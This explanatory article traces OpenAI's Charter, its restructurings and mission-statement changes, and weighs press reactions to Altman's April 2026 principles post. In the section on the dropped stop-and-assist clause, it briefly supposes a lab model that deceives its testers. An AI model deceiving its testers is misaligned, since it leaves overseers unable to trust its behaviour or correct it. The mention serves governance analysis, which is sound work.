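# Press and expert reactions to OpenAI's April 2026 principles

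## OpenAI, its Charter and its change into a company, 2015 to early 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 26 April 2026 it published "Our principles", a post of about 1,100 words in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles for its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The first news reports compared the post with the Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. Critics' main charge was that Altman had presented a commercial company's business choices as its mission. That charge depends on OpenAI's history. It began as a charity with no shareholders, wrote its Charter while still a charity, and then took on investors, first on restricted terms in 2019 and then on ordinary terms in 2025.

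### The nonprofit laboratory

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and they and other donors committed $1 billion. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

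OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from December 2015, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's registry of charities, was more guarded. Under the certificate, the corporation existed to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and would seek to open-source the technology "when applicable". It could not operate for anyone's private gain, and its property was irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes. That dedication is a large part of why two state attorneys general later had a say in what OpenAI could become.

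OpenAI received much less money than its donors had pledged. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, plus credits and discounts from cloud providers.

### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

The Charter is a short statement of the principles OpenAI would follow in pursuing its mission, which it describes as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is economic, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. OpenAI planned to try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. The Charter sets out its principles under four headings.

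Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The same section contains the Charter's best-known sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI was promising to put humanity's interests ahead of those of its staff or backers if they ever conflicted. It also said that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would act to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

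Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, partly answers the question of who could enforce such a duty. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

In "Long-term safety", OpenAI made a general commitment to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to promote the adoption of that research across the field. It also made a very specific commitment, the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development turning into a race that left no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even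 chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

Under the Charter's example, OpenAI should stop racing and offer its help if a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, but it could carry on if the chance were 30%. However, OpenAI named nobody to estimate the odds or decide which rivals are "value-aligned", and it did not spell out what assistance would involve. The words "might be" also make the trigger an illustration rather than a fixed threshold. The clause covers only careful rivals, so OpenAI made no such promise about reckless ones, against which a race would arguably be most dangerous.

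Under the third heading, "Technical leadership", however, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI changed society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Defenders of OpenAI's later pursuit of capital can cite this argument, since staying at the cutting edge turned out to be extremely expensive.

The Charter's "Cooperative orientation" section committed OpenAI to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods that would help society on the way to AGI. At the time this meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI warned in the same passage that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The Charter is therefore weak evidence for the complaint that OpenAI broke a promise of open research, and the 2015 announcement is better evidence.

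### Investors, with a cap

OpenAI changed its structure because of the cost of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. In March 2019 it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and that no existing legal form suited it (OpenAI, 2019). It created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds.

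On paper, the Charter was probably at its strongest in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also restated the stop-and-assist clause more bluntly, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors received nothing.

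In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. It abandoned that plan about a year later. OpenAI says that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022 and had more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024.

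### The October 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 investors supplied another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more conventional for-profit business. That December OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, has pointed out that it is largely up to the board how much weight to give that purpose. Under the plan, the new corporation would run and control OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

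Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. Former employees were among those who objected to it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the caps on profit would still be removed. Altman argued in a letter to staff that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The stop-and-assist clause seems to rest on a similar assumption, that one project will get well ahead and the others can then support it. Altman did not make this connection in the letter.

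OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", his term for technical work to limit AI's risks.

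The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It would have that right even with a much smaller stake than its current 26%. Commentary has often confused ownership with control. Ebrahim, for instance, wrote that with a 26% stake the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

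The Foundation may not use the right independently, because seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board at the closing. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to object. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October contains these among others:

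- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The company must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission.
- The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it.

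In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), campaigners who had fought the plan, including Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, called the result a substantial improvement on the December proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Under the 2019 structure, the mission took priority over profit in every decision. Now it does so only on safety and security, and directors may balance the two on other matters (the campaigners gave lobbying as an example). Shareholders other than the Foundation can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaigners also worried about the warrant, because it rewards the Foundation for fast growth and the Foundation is supposed to be able to tell the company to stop.

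The loss that mattered most to them concerned AGI. OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new terms Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, including to AGI models, and that an independent panel will verify whether AGI has arrived.

The Charter survived the restructuring, but its status was somewhat ambiguous. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice was firmer, listing the use of those principles among the commitments it had secured. But OpenAI did not write the Charter into the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the stop-and-assist clause therefore does not legally bind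 the company by itself. An attorney general might still try to hold OpenAI to the clause through the agreements. When OpenAI published its new principles in April 2026, people disagreed about whether the Charter still applied.

### The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the descriptions from OpenAI's nine returns for 2016 to 2024, which use six different wordings.

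| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI aims to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build "safe AI technology"; and to share its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about sharing its plans |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
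| 2022–2023 | OpenAI adds "safely": it will build AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The return for 2024 became public in November 2025, and Ebrahim drew wide attention to the missing word in February 2026. He took the deletion as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products. He also argued, more narrowly, that it is hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

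Later that month, Gioino (2026) covered the story for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI wrote this in December 2024, before the return was public, about a change it made in 2019, so it is not a reply to Ebrahim, although it looks like one in the article. The word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier return as Gioino reported, although all the earlier returns did mention "safe" AI technology.

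The old passage helps OpenAI in one respect, because it shows that the short wording was not new. The same sentence opens the 2018 Charter, and Not For Private Gain quoted it from OpenAI's articles of incorporation in an open letter of April 2025, months before anyone outside had seen the return. For several years OpenAI had one mission statement for the public and a longer one for the tax authority, and in the 2024 return it changed the longer one to match. Ebrahim's point about accountability is also weaker than it looks, since the agreements with the attorneys general impose safety duties that do not depend on the word appearing in the mission.

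The word "safely" is also missing from the founding announcement now on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it was made, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On the website, that sentence now ends "as possible". It is unclear when or why the wording changed.

The 2024 return also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which every version from 2016 to 2023 had included. This deletion received less attention than the other one and is harder to explain as tidying. By the time that return became public, OpenAI had shareholders with no cap on their profits.

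## What OpenAI published on 26 April 2026

Altman (2026) opens *Our principles* with a choice between two futures. Power could belong to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people at most kinds of thinking), or people could hold it "in a decentralized way". He thinks the second is much better and says OpenAI's goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people ...". He then restates the company's mission and lists the five principles.

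The danger Altman describes is about who controls superintelligence, but the goal is about who can use AI. Someone with a ChatGPT account can use a very capable model, but OpenAI still decides what the model will refuse, what it costs and when to withdraw it. So almost everyone could have access while a handful of companies remained in control. Altman partly addresses this in his first principle, where he adds democratic decision-making to access.

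### The "ring of power" post

Altman had explained his thinking more fully on his personal blog on 10 April. At 3:45 that morning, someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, but it bounced off and nobody was hurt. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that hours later he posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping to dissuade the next attacker. He also answered a critical New Yorker profile, which he called "incendiary" (he later took the word back), and said what he believed about AI.

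thezvi's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of this part. Altman wanted to account for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it", he wrote, and this creates a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In Tolkien's novels the ring corrupts those who hold it. For Altman the ring is not AGI itself but "the totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls it.

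He answered that nobody should have the ring. He saw two obvious ways to achieve this, which The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes as "individual empowerment and making sure democratic system stays in control". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder", but not to have all the power. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes another passage, in which he called it important that the democratic process "remains more powerful than companies".

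Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, looked to the ring passage for clues to the principles. The two posts are certainly close. All five principles have a forerunner in the extracts that thezvi and TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quote:

| Principle, 26 April | What Altman wrote on 10 April |
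|---|---|
| Democratization | "AI has to be democratized"; it is not right for a few labs to make the most consequential decisions |
| Empowerment | "Empowering all people" is a moral obligation for him |
| Universal prosperity | So is "working towards prosperity for everyone"; the world "deserves huge amounts of AI" |
| Resilience | "We urgently need a society-wide response to be resilient to new threats" |
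| Adaptability | "Adaptability is critical", because some current beliefs will turn out to be wrong |

Altman had stated the premise as early as February. According to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*, he said it would be "disastrously bad" to concentrate all AI power in one company or country, "even if it was in the name of safety". This view is in tension with the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would help a safety-conscious rival build AGI first.

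Mowshowitz agrees that no small group should control superintelligence, but he thinks distributing it widely also has a fatal problem. If everyone has a superintelligence, each person will be under pressure to let it run their affairs, because those who don't will lose out to those who do. People would soon become irrelevant, and this could happen even if developers had solved every technical safety problem. Altman does not address this objection in the principles. His second solution, democratic control, might answer it, since a legislature could limit what people hand over to AI. But democratic control would then have to be able to restrict individual empowerment, and he presents the two as supporting each other.

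### Democratization

Altman promises that OpenAI will resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". OpenAI can do part of this alone, by giving people access to AI. He also writes that "we need to ensure" that key decisions about AI come from democratic processes, follow egalitarian principles and are "not just made by AI labs". Legislatures and regulators would have to do most of that work, but he does not ask them for anything specific.

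He also does not specify which decisions are key, though releasing a much more capable model would presumably be one. A law requiring a government licence before release would satisfy his sentence, but a public consultation whose results OpenAI could ignore arguably would too. The word "just" leaves the labs a share of the decisions. His blog post was stronger on this point, because a democratic process more powerful than companies can overrule them.

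### Empowerment

The second principle is mainly about OpenAI's users. Altman believes AI can help everyone achieve their goals and be "happier and more fulfilled", and that society as a whole will benefit. He commits OpenAI to building products that reliably do increasingly valuable tasks, and to allowing users as much freedom as it reasonably can.

He qualifies that freedom with a responsibility to minimize harm, from catastrophes down to small-scale harms and gradual damage to society. He writes that OpenAI will be "erring on the side of caution" where the risks are uncertain, and will relax constraints as evidence accumulates. Under this rule, if a new model were unusually good at finding security flaws in software, OpenAI would refuse most requests for that kind of help at first and allow more if experience showed that misuse was rare.

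That is a real commitment, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a restriction. But OpenAI would gather much of the evidence itself and then judge it, and Altman doesn't say how much is enough. He mentions relaxing constraints but not tightening them when the evidence is bad, though he probably didn't mean to rule that out.

### Universal prosperity

Altman hopes for "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". He expects that if everyone has easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute behind it, people will find new ways to create value, and new science in particular will improve their lives. He accepts that the benefits may not spread by themselves, and says governments "may need to consider new economic models" that let everyone participate.

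This is a very soft request to governments. OpenAI had been more definite earlier in April, when it published a set of policy proposals. The most radical, according to Briefly's *Behind the Curtain*, was a nationally managed fund that would give every American citizen a direct stake in AI-driven growth. The fund does not appear in the principles.

OpenAI's own contribution is to build "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" and to develop technology that makes it much cheaper. Altman concedes that a lot of what OpenAI does may "look weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", vertical integration (doing in-house what a company might otherwise buy from suppliers), and the push to build data centers around the world. He writes that all this and "much more" is "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

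Keegan built the headline of his Sherwood News article, *Altman: We do “weird” things*, around this passage. Readers cannot check its claim about motive from the post, because a company that simply expected enormous sales might make the same purchases. Altman had given that reason too on 10 April. In the extract that TheWrap quotes, he describes his moral obligations and then predicts that demand for AI will be "essentially uncapped". In the principles he gives only the belief in prosperity as a reason.

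### Resilience and iterative deployment

The fourth principle concerns risks that Altman thinks no AI laboratory can handle alone. OpenAI will work on them with other companies, governments and society, and will make "significant use" of the OpenAI Foundation's resources. Altman gives two examples. The first is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, in which case society would need "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", defences such as cleaner indoor air that work against any germ. The second is cybersecurity, where he wants to use AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model earlier that month, and Platformer noted that it could find new vulnerabilities in decades-old open-source programs.

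Altman calls this an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems in successive steps so that it and society can learn from each, rather than developing a system privately for years and releasing it all at once. OpenAI releases a model somewhat more capable than the last, watches how people use and misuse it, and adjusts its safeguards. Meanwhile, schools, employers and lawmakers get used to what the model can do, and their reactions inform the next release. Altman argues that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". He had given this as one of the reasons for launching products "early and often" in an earlier essay, *Three Observations*.

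Iterative deployment works only if the steps are small enough, and far enough apart, for people to learn from one before the next arrives. Altman does not commit OpenAI to any interval. People must also be able to recover from a bad step, which might not be possible in his own pathogen example, because one misuse could start an epidemic. He seems aware of the limitation, and writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He says the company must also make its systems safe and keep working on technical alignment, the research into making AI systems do what people intend.

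The principle ends with the closest the post comes to a commitment to pause. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and rival AGI developers to make sure they have solved serious problems well enough "before proceeding further with our work". These problems may be societal as well as technical, so on a natural reading OpenAI might hold back a model it considered safe because, for instance, too many people were losing their jobs at once.

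But this is a forecast, and Altman does not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide whether a problem was serious or had been sufficiently solved. He also leaves out the hardest case, in which OpenAI believes a pause is necessary but its rivals refuse to join. The sentence could mean that OpenAI would then stop alone or that it would stop only as part of a joint effort, and the wording slightly favors the second reading.

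### Adaptability

Altman argues that the future is too unpredictable for fixed positions, so OpenAI must be ready to update its own. He acknowledges that the company has become "a much larger force in the world" in recent years. The most easily tested promise in the post is that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This commits the company to explaining changes, but not to giving notice of them or consulting anyone, and it sets no limit on what may change. Altman does not mention the Charter in the post or say whether the five principles replace it.

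To illustrate adaptability, Altman writes that OpenAI is "quite confident" universal prosperity will remain important, but can "imagine periods in the future" when it has to give up some empowerment for more resilience. For example, it might offer a model's strongest hacking abilities only to people who defend computer systems until they have repaired the worst flaws. ForkLog's *Altman Outlines Five OpenAI Principles for Achieving 'Universal AI Benefit'* reported that OpenAI "is willing to sacrifice some empowerment for greater resilience", as if Altman had already decided to do so.

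Still, the example is a notable concession from him. In *Three Observations* he also accepted that there would be trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment, but thought it important to trend towards empowerment as AGI came closer. In the principles he allows for a shift away from empowerment.

He also expects AI's emergent behaviors, meaning abilities and habits that its developers did not plan, to become "increasingly difficult to predict". Altman proposes to "embrace that uncertainty" by advancing capabilities carefully, deploying systems iteratively and learning from the results, though the rule about caution under uncertainty might seem to apply more strongly as prediction gets harder. He says OpenAI came to this strategy through its early nervousness about releasing its GPT-2 model, a worry he now considers misplaced.

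### The invitation to scrutiny, and how Altman presented the post

Altman closes by writing that it is "very fair to critique us on every decision" and that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny given the weight of what we are doing". He expects mistakes and promises that the company will "learn quickly and course-correct". He does not offer critics new information or a procedure for raising objections, although OpenAI's agreement with California already required it to report every year on its progress toward the mission.

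OpenAI put the post in the "Company" category of its website, with Altman as the only named author. He writes "we" almost throughout but does not say whether the board approved the text. His announcement on X that Sunday, which ForkLog reproduced, consisted of the title, the names of the five principles and a link. Reporters had to work out for themselves what kind of document it was. Keegan called it an update on the principles that guide the company, and mentioned that Altman had just revised OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Desmarais called it a new mission statement, although the mission was one of the few things Altman kept from 2018.

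## First reports compared the principles with the Charter, 27 and 28 April 2026

Business Insider's report of 27 April, which index.vn reposted, shaped much of the coverage. It compared Altman's post with the Charter and named three changes: OpenAI put less emphasis on AGI, it had made a "180-degree shift" on competition, and its commitments had become vaguer. Desmarais listed similar changes for Euronews and gave a section of her article to the missing stop-and-assist clause.

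Other outlets soon made the same points. Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* relayed Business Insider's comparison to South Korean readers, though the Charter was by then eight years old, not six. An article in Kashmir Reader combined Business Insider's count of the word "AGI" with a sentence almost identical to one of Desmarais's. In Germany, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also described Altman as rewriting the company's principles. Some of these articles borrowed from each other, so their agreement is weak evidence, but the principles and the Charter are short enough to check directly.

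### Fewer mentions of AGI

Business Insider correctly counted 12 uses of "AGI" in OpenAI's 2018 Charter and two in Altman's 2026 post. The drop is steeper relative to length, because the Charter has about 420 words and the post about 1,100. The term appears once every 35 words in the Charter and once every 550 in the post. Uses of "AI" on its own rose from five to 15.

The meaning of the count is less clear, and the evidence does not really support Desmarais's claim that OpenAI is "less concerned" with AGI than it was. One of Altman's two uses of the term is in the mission, which he kept. He also wrote that OpenAI's goal is to spread "truly general AI", which amounts to AGI, and he built his opening argument around superintelligence, a more ambitious technology that the Charter does not mention. His "ring of power" post, where Desmarais looked for clues, is about who should control AGI and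 hardly suggests that he is losing interest in it.

Graham Barlow noted the same change of vocabulary in his TechRadar article, *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*. He compared the post with an entry on Altman's blog from eleven months earlier, in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and concluded that the language had softened significantly. He is right about the tone, but the older passage is about superintelligence, which Altman still treated as a serious prospect in April 2026.

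The more important change is in how OpenAI describes AGI. The Charter treats it as an event, referring to the time "before AGI", the "path to AGI" and a rival coming close to building it. Altman writes instead of "each successive level of AI capability", a series with no obvious end. This matters for the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI can only step aside for a rival that is close to AGI if AGI is a definite point.

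AGI also became less important to OpenAI's main commercial contract that week. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison cites reporting by The Information that the two companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an expert panel would verify any announcement of AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI published new terms under which it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the provision had ended.

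This is better evidence than a word count that AGI had come to matter less, though it concerns OpenAI's contracts rather than its research. OpenAI was also soon using the word prominently again. In *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, it set itself the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". OpenAI had written about AGI in 2018 as something whose deployment it might one day influence, but by 2026 it was describing AGI as a product each person would have, which fits the post quite well.

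### Whether OpenAI put competition ahead of access

Business Insider's boldest claim was that the new document "implicitly states" that OpenAI will, if needed, put being competitive ahead of AI for everyone. As evidence, it quoted Altman's remark that OpenAI is now a much larger force in the world, his promise to be transparent about changes, and his example of a period when the company might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

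The claim depends on a misreading of that last phrase. In the post, "resilience" means society's protection against AI's dangers, so Altman is saying that OpenAI may sometimes have to restrict its users to protect everyone. Business Insider may have taken the word in its common business sense, a company's ability to withstand shocks. Its conclusion would make more sense on that reading, but nothing under Altman's heading "Resilience" is about the company's own survival.

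OpenAI would probably lose customers by making the trade Altman describes, since a company that withholds a model's strongest abilities cannot sell them widely. But a company could instead cite safety as a reason to keep its best model for itself and a few partners, and gain an advantage over everyone else. Altman does not rule that out, but Business Insider did not make this argument, and it would be a prediction about how OpenAI might abuse the principle rather than a reading of what he wrote.

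The phrase "180-degree shift" is also too strong. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing in one situation only. Otherwise, it thought it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which in practice meant competing hard. Business Insider quoted that sentence, but as an example of the Charter's focus on AGI.

Barlow had a better argument for a similar conclusion. Altman wants to get AI to as many people as possible. Barlow wrote in TechRadar that in the technology industry this usually means shipping faster, building AI into more products and reaching more users, so OpenAI would have to become more competitive to meet its goal. This argument doesn't depend on reading a hidden meaning into the sentence about resilience. But it doesn't show that competition would reduce access. If OpenAI cuts its prices to win customers from Anthropic, more people can afford its models. The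 two aims would conflict if, for example, compute became scarce and large companies outbid the public for it. Altman doesn't say what OpenAI would do in that case.

By the end of the year, OpenAI was openly defending competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". On this view, competition helps people keep access to AI, whereas Business Insider had assumed that OpenAI would have to choose between competition and access.

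### The missing stop-and-assist clause

Business Insider and Desmarais both correctly reported that Altman does not mention stepping aside for another project. Desmarais described the Charter clause more fully and included its example of a trigger. OpenAI had promised to stop competing, which need not mean shutting anything down, but she described this as a promise to put a stop to its own models.

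Both outlets discussed the omission alongside OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. Business Insider reported that investors valued Anthropic at around $1 trillion on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their shares, and OpenAI in the mid-$800 billions. Desmarais put both companies' valuations at about $800 billion. She also wrote that OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon in February after Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted use of its models, and that some users had boycotted ChatGPT as a result.

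Neither outlet had evidence of why OpenAI dropped the clause. Readers could easily infer that it did so because a safety-conscious rival had caught up, and that may be true. Another possibility, based on Altman's May 2025 letter to staff, is that he thought the clause was out of date in a world with many AGI companies.

Desmarais reported the sentence in the post that comes closest to a substitute, in which Altman expects OpenAI to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. She did not compare it with the clause, and Business Insider left it out. The two commitments differ in almost every respect:

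| | Stop-and-assist clause, 2018 | Working with other AGI efforts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems need solving |
| Who the partners are | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project | Governments, international agencies and other AGI developers, with no test of their values |
| What OpenAI does | Stops competing with the project and assists it | Collaborates until the problems are "sufficiently solved", then continues its own work |
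| How firmly OpenAI puts it | "We commit" | "We expect there will be periods where we need to" |

If Anthropic were 18 months from building AGI and OpenAI were three years away, OpenAI should, under the clause, stop competing and offer its help, assuming it accepted Anthropic as value-aligned. Under Altman's 2026 sentence, the two companies might agree on some safety tests and then keep competing. If five laboratories were level and one discovered that its most capable model was deceiving its testers, only Altman's sentence would apply, because the clause requires a careful project to be ahead. His sentence would also cover careless developers, which the clause never did.

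The new promise deals with a different problem from the old one, arguably one that was more likely to arise in 2026. It does not replace OpenAI's willingness to give up first place, which made the old promise distinctive, and OpenAI could keep both promises without contradicting itself.

The clause is harder to reconcile with the principle of democratization, because helping one rival to build AGI first would concentrate power, at least for a time. If OpenAI later did not want to step aside, it could say that it was resisting the concentration of power. The Charter contains a similar warning about concentrated power, but there OpenAI accepted the risk of one leading project because it feared a careless race more. Altman does not weigh the two dangers against each other in the post.

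### "We will", "we commit" and "we need"

Business Insider based its complaint about vagueness partly on wording. It wrote that the Charter's language "centered on" the phrases "we will", "we commit" and "we expect", which OpenAI used repeatedly to set safety goals for itself and its employees. A count of the relevant phrases gives mixed results.

| Phrase | Charter | Our principles |
|---|---|---|
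| "We commit" | 3 | 0 |
| "We are committed" | 2 | 1 |
| "We will" | 3 | 6 |
| "We expect" | 1 | 1 |
| "We need" (including one "we also need") | 0 | 7 |

The loss of "we commit" supports Business Insider, but "we will" has doubled. As for "we expect", OpenAI used it in the Charter to predict that it would publish less of its research, which is not much of a safety goal. Counting cannot settle the matter, because a company can write "we will" in front of almost anything. Altman put it in front of these six:

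| What Altman wrote | What it requires of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will resist AI's potential to concentrate power | To give everyone access to AI; he names no other specific action |
| It will work with companies, governments and society on new risks | To take part in joint work of some kind |
| It will make "significant use" of the Foundation's resources | To see that the Foundation spends money on resilience, in an amount he leaves open |
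| It will be transparent about changes to its operating principles | To explain when, how and why it changed them |
| It "will not get everything right" | Nothing, since this is a prediction |
| It "will learn quickly and course-correct" | To correct its mistakes, with OpenAI deciding what counts as one |

Of these, only a breach of the transparency promise would be fairly easy for an outsider to detect. The promise about the Foundation is an odd one for the company's chief executive to make, because under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors have their own duties to the mission and to the public, and they decide how to spend its money. They had already announced their $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience six months earlier.

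The Charter's three "we will" sentences are about as vague as the comparable ones in the principles. OpenAI says it will attempt to build AGI (which it already wanted to do), work out the details of any agreement to assist a rival, and cooperate with other institutions.

A better test is whether a commitment could require OpenAI to give up something it wants. The stop-and-assist clause passes easily, since OpenAI would have to give up the race to AGI. The sentence about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity also passes, if less clearly, because OpenAI would have to put the public first when its backers' interests conflicted with the public's. In the post, the best candidate is Altman's rule about erring on the side of caution. OpenAI would lose some business while it waited for evidence that a use was safe, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the race.

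Business Insider was therefore right that the commitments had weakened, and it chose a good example in the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But its argument about the three phrases was weak, because that sentence contains none of them.

The figure for "we need" is more informative. Writing that "we need" something describes a necessity without promising to meet it, and in the post it is often unclear who "we" are. Altman means OpenAI when he writes that "we need to build products" and everybody when he writes that "we need a society-wide approach" to pathogens. The need for huge amounts of AI infrastructure could be OpenAI's or everybody's. Business Insider reported it as something the world needs, but Altman immediately turns to OpenAI's own spending on compute and data centers, so he probably had his company in mind as well.

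This supports Business Insider's claim that OpenAI had turned from making commitments for itself to making suggestions for others, and Desmarais's description of "vague society-wide callouts". In Altman's defence, some of these tasks do belong to others, since OpenAI cannot promise that a legislature will adopt a new economic model. But he could have committed OpenAI to supporting a particular law or accepting the result of a particular democratic process, and he did not.

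### TechRadar's complaint about flexibility

Barlow wrote in TechRadar that after reading the whole document he was still not entirely sure what OpenAI's principles were. He thought principles should be "clear and emphatic", and that these were softer and gave OpenAI more room for manoeuvre than before. They reminded him of Groucho Marx's joke about having other principles for anyone who doesn't like the first ones. He also found them contradictory, because safety requires restraint while reaching huge numbers of people requires speed.

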